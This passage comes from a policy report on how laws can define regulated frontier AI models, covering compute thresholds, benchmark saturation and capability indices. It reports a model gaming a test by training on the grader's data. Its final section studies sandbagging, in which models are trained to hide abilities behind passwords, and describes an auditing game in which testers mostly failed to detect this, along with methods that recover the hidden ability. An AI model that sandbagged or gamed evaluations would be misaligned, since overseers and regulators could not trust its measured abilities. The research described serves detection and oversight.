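| 2026 | 2 × 10^26 | $140 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2027 | 6.7 × 10^25 | $36 million | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2028 | 2.2 × 10^25 | $9 million | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2029 | 7.4 × 10^24 | $2.4 million | No | No | Yes |
| 2030 | 2.5 × 10^24 | $600,000 | No | No | Yes |

After a year, models with the ability can fall below the American compute threshold, and after three years they can fall below the EU's. A fixed score always covers these models, but by 2030 it applies to any university department or startup that can raise $600,000. Algorithmic progress therefore makes a compute threshold under-inclusive, but it makes a fixed score over-inclusive only if the newly covered models are harmless.

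Whether the law should cover the $600,000 model depends on what the score measures. If the score marks a dangerous ability, that model is as dangerous as the first one to reach it, and the law is right to cover it, though finding enough inspectors will be difficult. If the score marks general knowledge, like the 70% on MMLU proposed in 2023, the law will soon cover many ordinary chatbots. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU than GPT-3 did, with the same amount of training compute. A compute threshold would therefore treat the two models alike, but a benchmark threshold set between their scores would cover only gpt-oss-20b.

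A definition that describes an ability in words works like a fixed score, unless officials quietly raise the standard as models improve. Spending thresholds and relative definitions continue to identify the leading models as methods improve, so both eventually exclude cheaper models that match what earlier leaders could do.

### Larger budgets push models over the line

Compute thresholds also become too broad, because companies spend more on training. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold each year. At that rate, the largest training runs grow tenfold about every 17 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that if this growth continued until 2030, the largest models could use about 3,000 times as much compute as today's.

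Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would cross each threshold by 2028. They worked in three steps:

1. They projected that the total computation used for AI would grow about 4.1 times a year, a weighted average of a historical trend and another researcher's forecast.
2. They assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
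3. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives the median results, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| End of year | All models above 10^25 FLOP | All models above 10^26 FLOP | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
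|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The number of models above a fixed threshold grows faster every year, whereas a threshold tied to the largest current model covers about 15 new models each year. That stability is attractive to an agency with a fixed staff.

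When Kumar and Manning applied their method to 2020 through 2023, the intervals contained every actual count. This is a weak test because they built the method with data from the same years. They also worked from a database of notable models, so the medians are more likely to be too low than too high, especially for models far behind the leaders.

The forecast for the EU threshold was on track by mid-2025. Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, about halfway between the forecast medians of 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025. It could not rule out that another 22 models had also reached the threshold. There seems to be no equally thorough count for December 2026. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that people expected tens more models to pass the threshold within months.

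The American threshold is harder to check. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) separately forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80. Recent evidence suggests a number toward the low end of that range. Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 stayed at or below 10^26. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on further training of a smaller model. Ho wrote in February that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which suggests that compute may have recently grown more slowly than its long-run trend of five times a year.

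Epoch AI has to estimate the training compute of many closed models from their benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. It estimates 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5, so with an error of that size the model could be above or below the American threshold. A regulator with access to company records would have more accurate figures, but the public relies partly on benchmarks to know which models are above a compute threshold, even though the threshold was supposed to make benchmarks unnecessary.

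### Ability that the training count leaves out

Since late 2024, developers have trained reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. This takes much more computation per question, none of which counts as training compute. For a model that uses 50 billion parameters per token, at two operations per parameter, a 1,000-token answer takes about 10^14 operations, and 100,000 tokens of working take at least 10^16. The model's training compute is the same either way, but the longer attempt may solve a hard problem that the shorter one fails.

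Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from 10 times more pre-training compute, according to Epoch AI. On those tests, a reasoning model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would match an older kind of model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but California's law would cover only the older kind.

Small reasoning models give the clearest evidence that compute is no longer a reliable measure of ability. The capability scores below come from Ho and colleagues, and the compute estimates come from Epoch AI. The best models' capability scores rose by about 0.55 a year.

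| OpenAI model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.60 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 2.09 |
| o1-mini, high setting | Probably below 10^25 | 2.16 |
| o3-mini, high setting | Probably below 10^25 | 2.29 |
| o4-mini, high setting | Probably below 10^25 | 2.47 |

By these figures, o4-mini is about eight months of frontier progress ahead of GPT-4.5, yet its training compute probably falls below even the EU's threshold. The comparison somewhat overstates o4-mini's lead because the benchmarks lean toward mathematics and reasoning. But a compute threshold would still miss a model that is strong at reasoning and takes little compute to train.

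*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) predicted this problem early that year. The EU Act refers to the cumulative compute used to train a model, and Caputo argues that regulators would have to stretch this phrase quite far to include the source of a reasoning model's ability. Caputo also expected more companies to produce frontier models once scale mattered less, which would make it harder for officials to rely on monitoring a few well-known developers.

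Benchmark scores include the benefit of long answers only if the testers allow them. A law that sets a threshold score must therefore also specify how much computation the model may use per question. A low limit would miss abilities that a determined attacker could pay for. As computation gets cheaper, more people can afford long answers, so a model could become more dangerous after its release without any change to the model.

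Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, also lets a developer reach a given ability with less compute. It takes less than learning from raw web text because the stronger model's answers are clean and aimed at the tasks the developer cares about. Epoch AI recounts that DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of the training compute. If a developer could do the same with a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train, the copy would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP and fall below both thresholds. DistilBERT was tiny by today's standards, so the saving for a frontier model may be quite different.

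The usual count leaves out the compute that went into the stronger model. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest multiplying a distilled model's compute by up to ten, which would bring this copy to as much as 3 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold but below the American one.

Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that distillation needs a strong model to copy. It reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability, but does not by itself produce a model better than the best one available. If the first model with a dangerous ability took a lot of compute, the law would have covered it, and officials would know what to expect from the copies, though the warning may be short. Ho cites DeepSeek, which seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months using less training compute, and thinks this is easier to understand if DeepSeek used a lot of distillation.

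### Thresholds that follow the technology

One fix is to set the threshold in effective compute. For example, a law could cover any model equivalent to one trained with 10^26 FLOP using the methods of December 2024, and officials would multiply each new model's compute by the algorithmic progress since then. But they would have to choose a rate of progress, and the three rates below give very different answers for a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in December 2026.

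| Assumed progress per year | Effective compute (FLOP) | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | 8.8 × 10^25 | No |
| 3 times | 1.8 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 10 times | 2 × 10^27 | Yes, by a factor of 20 |

A single rate would also be unfair to developers with worse methods than the leaders. Measuring each developer's efficiency separately would be more accurate, but that would require officials to test the developer's models, and they could then use the test results directly. There is also no neutral baseline for measuring efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of ever-larger models improves by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs and not at all compared with ordinary Transformers.

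Still, keeping a threshold fixed also means assuming that the rate of progress is zero, and nearly all the evidence contradicts that. A legislature that only wants a filter could adopt a cautious rate, such as twofold a year, and accept that it will sometimes be wrong.

That has the same effect as lowering the threshold on a schedule, which is simpler. A statute could start at 10^26 at the end of 2026 and divide by three every year, giving 3.3 × 10^25 at the end of 2027 and 1.1 × 10^25 at the end of 2028. Developers would know the threshold years ahead and would not have to measure anyone's efficiency. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly argues that to keep detecting models of a given ability, inspectors have to monitor more and more compute, or monitor a large amount from the start.

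The drawback of lowering the threshold is that it would cover more models. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, a threshold near 10^25 at the end of 2028 would cover about 165 models, compared with 81 if it had stayed at 10^26. Many of the extra models would be far behind the leaders by then.

A legislature that wants to cover only the leading models needs to raise its compute threshold over time. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to do this or cope with a large number of models. The same technical trend is therefore a reason to lower the threshold if the law targets a fixed level of danger and to raise it if the law targets the frontier, so a single compute figure can't serve both aims.

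Tying the threshold to the largest current model raises it automatically as larger models are trained, but assumes that the largest model is also among the best. In early 2025 the largest known training run was Grok-3's, at about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold at a tenth of that would have been about 4.6 × 10^25. By Epoch AI's estimates, this would have covered GPT-4.5 but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which used about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Yet Ho and colleagues rate Claude 3.7 Sonnet above GPT-4.5 when it has time to reason, at 2.22 against 2.09.

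## How long a benchmark score keeps its meaning

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ranking above GPT-4.5 is based on benchmark scores, which become less reliable over time even when every developer is honest. Once models reach the top of a test, it no longer distinguishes between them. Questions leak into training data, answer keys contain mistakes, and some tests have little to do with the harm that legislators fear. The same model can also get very different scores depending on how the tester runs it.

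### Cybench, from 17.5% to 100%

Stanford University researchers released Cybench, a public test of hacking ability, in August 2024 and meant it to stay relevant "for years to come" (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024). It contains 40 tasks from professional "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams break into deliberately vulnerable software to find a secret string of text. The researchers measured difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve each task, which ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours. Without hints, none of the eight models they tested solved a task that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes.

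Models reached a perfect score about 18 months later. The table uses the Stanford team's first result and Anthropic's later tests of its own models.

| Model | Date | Cybench tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | August 2024 | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 100% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 100% |

The first row is not strictly comparable with the others. The Stanford team gave each model one attempt of at most 15 steps, while Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 tasks many times each and corrected some grading errors. In its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative" about the best models.

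The last two rows show that a law could not use a Cybench threshold to cover Mythos Preview and exempt Opus 4.6. Anthropic put Opus 4.6 on general sale but withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. When Anthropic asked the models to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably. For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic highlighted results on tests other than Cybench, including the Firefox test and two newer benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

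### How quickly tests saturate

Cybench's lifespan was fairly typical. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. CyberGym, which asks models to reproduce 1,507 known software flaws, came out in June 2025. Mythos Preview scored 83% on it in April 2026, and by that June Epoch AI considered the benchmark essentially saturated.

The most systematic study is by Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They count a benchmark as saturated when nobody can reliably tell the top models apart and those models are close to the highest score that seems achievable. To measure this, they take the gap between the best and fifth-best scores and compare it with the statistical error expected in that gap:

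saturation index = e^(−(gap ÷ error)²)

The index runs from 0 to 1, and they treat 0.7 or more as high. Suppose a test has 400 questions, and the best and fifth-best models score 95% and 92%. Their method gives an error of about 7.8 percentage points, and so an index of about 0.86. If the scores were 60% and 40%, the error would be 15.5 points and the index about 0.19.

Of the 60 benchmarks studied, 29 had an index of at least 0.7. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. Tests with more questions and tests written by experts held up better. One weakness of the index is that it is also high when five models all score 30%, even though a better model could still score well above them.

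Saturation weakens relative definitions more than fixed-score ones. If a law covers models that score above 50%, the test can still sort models around that line when all the leaders score 98%, but legislators can no longer raise the line high enough to pick out the leaders. A relative definition depends on how far a model is behind the leaders, which the test no longer shows.

Keeping the questions secret does not prevent saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public benchmarks and those with private questions, though only four of the 60 were private. Models can become good enough to answer everything on a secret test without having seen it. The US government's classified hacking benchmark will therefore need harder tasks from time to time.

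### Leaked questions and wrong answers

A model that has seen a test's answers during training can score well without having the ability being tested. In another set of hacking contests that Zhang and colleagues describe, Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 finals but scored no points on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. The later contest may have been harder, but the model may also have learned from published solutions to the earlier one.

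Cybench now has the same problem. Its tasks date from 2022 to 2024, and the contest organizers published detailed solutions, so the training data of later models may include them. Memorization could explain some of the rise from 17.5% to 100%, although the Firefox results show that hacking ability also improved.

A capable model can also find the answers during the test. In one of Anthropic's tests of research ability, Mythos Preview had to build a forecasting model. It found the data the grader would use and trained its forecaster on it. Anthropic was able to exclude such runs from the final scores only because it had checked the records of what the model did.

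Mistakes in the answer key are common even in carefully made tests. FrontierMath is a set of research-level mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set. If a law had applied to models that reached a certain FrontierMath score, the update alone could have brought a previously exempt model under it.

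Errors can also cap scores. ExploitGym asks models to turn 898 real software flaws into working attacks that run the attacker's own code. It estimates that this is possible for only 60% to 70% of the flaws. On that estimate, a law with a threshold of 75% would cover no model, however dangerous.

### What a test leaves out

A benchmark can measure the wrong thing even if its answer key is perfect. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters*, a review of language model benchmarks, found that roughly half test abstract qualities such as "reasoning" without defining them clearly, and that 38% of those reviewed reuse existing benchmarks or exams. A model that passes a medical exam may still be bad at most of a doctor's job, because the exam tests only a small part of it.

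Hacking tests have a similar gap. An attacker has to find a weakness in software and then build an attack that uses it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which measure only the second skill. Mythos Preview scored well ahead of earlier models on them. Epoch AI found no public test of the first skill that the leading models had not saturated.

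The practical evidence on finding flaws was mixed. Companies that used Mythos Preview reported a far larger number of serious flaws than before, but they had also started spending much more to look for them. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding weaknesses. A law that relied on the available benchmarks could therefore have missed this half of the danger for some time before Mythos.

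Tests can exaggerate danger too. Contest tasks usually test one skill in a self-contained puzzle, whereas a real attack may require exploiting several weaknesses in sequence. Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but the simulation had no defenders. This result shows that the model can attack small, poorly protected networks, but not that it could break into a well-defended bank.

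### One model, two scores

OpenAI announced its model o3 in December 2024 and the smaller o3-mini in January 2025. Each had one FrontierMath score of 10% or less and another of at least 25%. Epoch AI ran o3-mini itself and got 11%, according to a comment by its staff on the forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. The commenter guessed that the higher score came from some combination of extra computation, tools, better surrounding software and majority voting over many answers. Customers could not get that performance from the model. If a law had set the threshold at 20%, o3-mini would have been covered or exempt depending on whose test counted.

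Small choices in how a test is run also affect the score. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that Epoch AI compared four popular programs for running GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions. The programs use different prompts and allow different amounts of randomness in the model's answers. The same model scored between 74% and 80% depending on the configuration.

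The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has measured the effect of extra computation most carefully. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six leading models use far more tokens than usual. The models could submit answers repeatedly and summarize their earlier work when it grew too long. The table shows the average gain from raising the token limit alone.

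| Benchmark | Usual limit on tokens | Raised limit | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

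The gains on the first two tests varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The institute's hacking tasks are more relevant to the law. All ten models it ran on 71 of these tasks were still improving at its limit of 50 million tokens, so even the institute did not find out how well they could do.

On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts raised the score by a factor of 1.4 without feedback, and doubled it when the tester told the model whether each answer was right. A real hacker usually gets this kind of feedback, because an attack either works or fails.

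Giving a model more tools does not always raise its score. Zhang and colleagues gave two models a more flexible way to control the computer in Cybench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 17.5% to 20%, but GPT-4o's fell from 17.5% to 10%. If a law required the same tools for every model, testing would be consistent, but the scores could understate what some models can do.

For two laboratories to get the same result, a legal text or the regulator's guidance would have to specify at least:

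- the exact version of the model, its reasoning setting, and whether the developer's safeguards are on. An early version of Mythos Preview was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave its partners was much better
- the version of the questions and answer key, and who or what grades the answers
- the prompt, the tools and the software around the model
- the limits on tokens and time, the number of attempts, and what the model learns after each one
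- how to combine repeated runs, and what to do when the result is too close to the threshold to be certain.

Epoch AI's instructions for FrontierMath show how much detail it takes to specify the conditions of a benchmark test. They give the full prompt, a hard limit of one million tokens, a point at which the model must answer, the version numbers of eight programming libraries, and a 30-second limit on running any piece of code.

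The last item in the list matters most for short tests. If Cybench's 40 tasks are a random sample of similar tasks, a model that can solve half of all such tasks could easily score from 35% to 65%. With FrontierMath's 338 problems, the range would be about 45% to 55%.

A fixed set-up that suits today's models may underestimate later ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually benefit more from a large token budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early as the budget grew, while most of the later ones kept improving. A limit of one million tokens written into law in 2026 might therefore miss much of what a 2028 model can do. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets. A law could then cover any model that reaches the threshold at a cost of up to, say, $10,000 per task, so the token limit would rise as computation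 got cheaper.

### Placing many tests on one scale

Even a perfectly specified test eventually becomes too easy. A composite index gets around this by combining many tests, so that new ones can take over from old ones. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI built on the method of Ho and colleagues. It works in four steps:

1. Epoch AI collects scores from many benchmarks, 41 according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Each model has taken only some of them, but the sets overlap.
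2. It assumes that each model has a single level of capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The slope describes how sharply scores rise as capability increases.
3. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best explain all the scores at once.
4. Epoch AI sets the units by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

The second step uses a formula from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives it as:

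expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. To go from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is steeper, so it separates similar models better, but leading models pass through its useful range much sooner.

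An invented example shows how a new test replaces an old one. Suppose an old test has a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.1. Model X scores 73% on it, which implies a capability of 140. X also takes a new test with the same slope and scores 27%, which implies a difficulty of 150 for the new test. A year later, model Y takes only the new test and scores 73%, so its capability is 160. Y should score about 95% on the old test, where it would be hard to distinguish from better models. The real calculation uses many models, because one model could be unusually good or bad at one of the tests.

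The resulting scale seems to measure something general. Ho and colleagues compared models' capability levels with estimates of the length of task each model can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length, while the median individual benchmark with enough data to compare explained 62%.

### Whether a threshold on the index would last

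A threshold of 150 would mean "about as capable overall as GPT-5". It would keep that meaning even after every test GPT-5 took had saturated, because the scale has no maximum. This is a clear advantage over a law that names a single benchmark. Ordinary models would still cross any fixed threshold as methods improved, but legislators could raise this one without finding a new test.

However, the index still needs benchmarks that are hard for the newest models. Anthropic makes its own version from roughly 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It found that most of these benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made the model's position on the index very uncertain. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, so a model that scored above 90% on almost everything would get no ECI, even though it would obviously belong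 above the threshold.

A model's score may also shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when it adds results. New benchmarks are a likely cause, because few models do well on them at first, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such tests. A law could deal with this by using the calculation published on the day a company released its model. It would also have to specify whose index to use, since Anthropic's figures are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

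Whoever chooses the benchmarks has considerable influence over how capable a model appears. Anthropic calls this choice its greatest uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Models from different developers also have different strengths. In Ho and colleagues' data, some Claude models did better than the index predicted on a programming test and worse on a test involving images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* objects to using one number and estimates four separate skills instead.

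A general average can hide a narrow skill, which is its greatest weakness for a law about dangerous abilities. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so the ten-person firm's hacking model could break into networks as well as the leading models and still score far below the threshold.

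Epoch AI has partly filled this gap with a separate Cyber ECI, which adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks (*Domain-specific ECI*). A model can have a Cyber ECI score without a general one, so a law could cover any model that passes either a general or a cyber threshold. That would include the firm's model. Pathogens would need their own scale, with enough tests at different levels of difficulty.

The narrower scale is still imprecise. An early version from June 2026 put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. That is precise enough to identify an unusual leap, but it would leave unclear whether many models near a threshold had crossed it.

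## Whether a model can be trained to score low, and whether testers can tell

The errors described so far arise even when a developer wants an accurate score, but a developer that wants to avoid a law's duties has a reason to want a low one. Researchers have repeatedly trained models to do badly on a test while keeping the ability it measures. Attempts to recover the hidden ability have usually succeeded, but it has been much harder to tell whether a model is hiding an ability or lacks it.

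### Four reasons for a low score

Suppose a law covers models that score above 50% on a hacking test, and a model scores 10%. There are four possible explanations:

- The model is bad at hacking.
- The developer has removed the ability with further training.
- The model refuses the tasks, or a safeguard around it blocks them.
- The model is sandbagging. It could do the tasks but strategically underperforms on the test, either because its developer trained it to or because of something it learned without anyone intending it.

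Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) write in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* that sandbagging differs from ordinary failure and from refusals for safety reasons because it depends on context, meaning that the same model would do better in other circumstances.

It is hard to confirm that a model has lost a dangerous ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) notes growing evidence that many techniques meant to remove such an ability only hide it, and that the right prompt can often bring it back. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer could accidentally create a sandbagging model this way. Officials who hear that a company has removed an ability therefore have to test the model as carefully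 as if they suspected the company of hiding it.

When versions of a model have different safeguards, testers must decide which version to test. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5, for general use, passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, lacks some of these safeguards. Anthropic's November releases, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also share one underlying model.

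Anthropic says that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But a hacking test consists largely of the kind of request that triggers them, so much of Fable 5's score would come from Opus 4.8's answers. A law based on tests of each product as sold could therefore cover Mythos 5 and exempt Fable 5. If legislators worry about theft of the model or its use inside the company, the law should require a test of the underlying model without safeguards. If they worry about misuse by customers, testers should use the public version and try to get around its safeguards.

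Greenblatt and colleagues also distinguish the abilities a model exhibits from those it possesses. A model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. Asking a model to translate French like a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French-English dictionary into the prompt is not, because the dictionary supplies the ability. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one because nobody can try every prompt. A model that fails a hacking task might have completed it with a different prompt.

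### Models built to hide an ability

According to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that frontier models could do worse on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their general performance. They also found that a model's handlers could control its scores more or less as they liked. Under a fixed-score definition, a developer could therefore aim for a score just below the threshold, which would look less suspicious than a very low one.

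Van der Weij's group and Greenblatt's also trained password-locked models, which show an ability only when the prompt contains a secret phrase. In Greenblatt and colleagues' version, the model answers well when given the password and otherwise imitates a much weaker model. If a method fails to recover the ability without the password, researchers can use the password to check whether the ability is still there or has been lost.

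These experiments show that concealment is possible. They are weaker evidence of how often it would work against a determined regulator, because that depends on what the regulator's testers can do with the model.

### A blind test of the testers

The most realistic evidence comes from a contest that Taylor and colleagues ran at the UK AI Security Institute with Anthropic and the safety research organization FAR.AI. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two were password-locked, and the other three did not sandbag. A blue team of about the same size received the models and their scores on tests of reasoning, programming, science, hacking and tic-tac-toe, and had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

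The red team was allowed to give its models harmless quirks, such as double negatives or sudden changes of language, to confuse the blue team. The blue team had the models' weights and an honest small model for comparison. It had 160 person-hours in the first phase, when it could not train the models, and another 80 in the second, when it could train them.

The table shows how likely the blue team thought it was that each model was sandbagging on at least one test.

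| Model | What it really was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid its ability on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hid its ability only on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with odd phrasing | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. Random guessing would have done slightly better on average. To win, the team had to give every sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every honest one at most 50%, which probably made its estimates more extreme than its real opinions.

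The first phase went wrong because the blue team relied mainly on reading the models' answers and trying different prompts. Cedar made the same kinds of mistakes as a weaker model, so nothing in its answers looked deliberate. The blue team recommended deploying only Cedar out of the five models. The honest models' quirks looked like signs of deceit. Some prompts, including ones unrelated to the task, raised honest models' scores as much as Cedar's.

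Yew was a small model with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked much larger than it was. The blue team expected more from a model of its apparent size and treated its weak results as suspicious. A regulator could likewise wrongly accuse a company whose huge training run went badly.

A regulator with legal powers would have some advantages over this blue team, because it could ask for earlier versions of the model and its training records. The rules of the game barred the blue team from working out which original models the red team had started from. But the game also limited the red team, which could not train its models specifically to defeat methods that read their internal activity. The game had only one blue team and ten models, five of them easier ones in a practice round, so it can reveal weaknesses in the methods but can't give a reliable detection rate.

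### Simpler signs of deliberate failure

Other researchers have looked for signs of sandbagging that testers could find without access to a model's weights. One idea comes from psychologists who test whether patients are faking memory loss. On 100 questions with four choices each, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 right by guessing. Guessing would produce a score of 10 less than once in a thousand tries, so a person who scores 10 almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

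Language models do not reliably show this sign. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform tended to favor certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. Llama-3-8B did this so strongly that shuffling the choices could expose it. *Option-Order Randomisation* tests this approach. The check works only for multiple-choice questions, and a more sophisticated model could evade it by imitating an honest model's answer pattern.

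Asking the model directly is no more reliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked ordinary models 11 questions about sandbagging, such as whether they had been trained to underperform on certain tests. Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed on three of the questions and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on six.

Another model can sometimes spot the deception by reading the answers. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rate how suspicious each answer looked. It reliably separated their sandbagging models from weaker honest ones, even when it saw only the final answers and not the reasoning. GPT-5-mini seems to have done better than the blue team, perhaps because Jang and colleagues had trained their models to follow explicit strategies for underperforming, while Cedar had no visible strategy to find.

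### Training the ability back out

The most effective way to recover a hidden ability is to train the model further on correct answers to the task. If the ability is still present, the model needs very little training to show it, usually far less than it would need to learn the ability from scratch.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on password-locked models with about seven billion parameters, using programming, mathematics, multiple-choice exams and explaining errors in code as the tasks. Taylor and colleagues repeated the approach on a model ten times as large, and Jang and colleagues tried it on reasoning models with 14 billion parameters.

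| Experiment | Training on correct answers | Ability recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt and colleagues, tasks with long answers | Often a single example | Most of it |
| Greenblatt and colleagues, multiple-choice exam | A few hundred examples | Most of it |
| Taylor and colleagues, Cedar and Oak | One example of each task | All of it |
| Jang and colleagues, biology questions | 10 training steps, drawing on 2,560 examples | Accuracy rose from 80% to 98% |
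| Jang and colleagues, programming | About 80 to 100 training steps | All of it |

A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so each example gives the model little to learn from. A full solution to a programming problem contains much more information, which may explain why one such example is often enough.

This method produced the blue team's only success against a sandbagging model in the second phase. One worked example raised Cedar's scores sharply on several tasks, and the team changed its estimate from 25% to 96%. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking tasks. When Taylor and colleagues did so after the game, one example raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

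That figure would have misled the blue team about how much Oak was hiding, because the password raised its score by only 13 points and the rest of the gain came from ordinary improvement. Honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test from a single example, so the blue team continued to think it was sandbagging. Further training is therefore much better at removing sandbagging than at proving that it occurred.

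Oak also shows why testers need examples of the right task. Training on reasoning or ordinary programming problems did not improve its hacking score, and the blue team took this as a sign of honesty. Cedar hid its abilities broadly, and an example from the science test raised its hacking score by 17 points. Greenblatt and colleagues had earlier found that examples from one subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. A developer trying to avoid a law about hacking would have no reason to hide anything else, so its model would probably resemble Oak more than Cedar.

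### When there are no correct answers to copy

Testers who lack correct answers may still be able to recognize them. If so, they can use reinforcement learning to reward the model's successful attempts. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, this recovered most of the hidden programming ability. It worked much less well in mathematics, because the locked model imitated a very weak model and so rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

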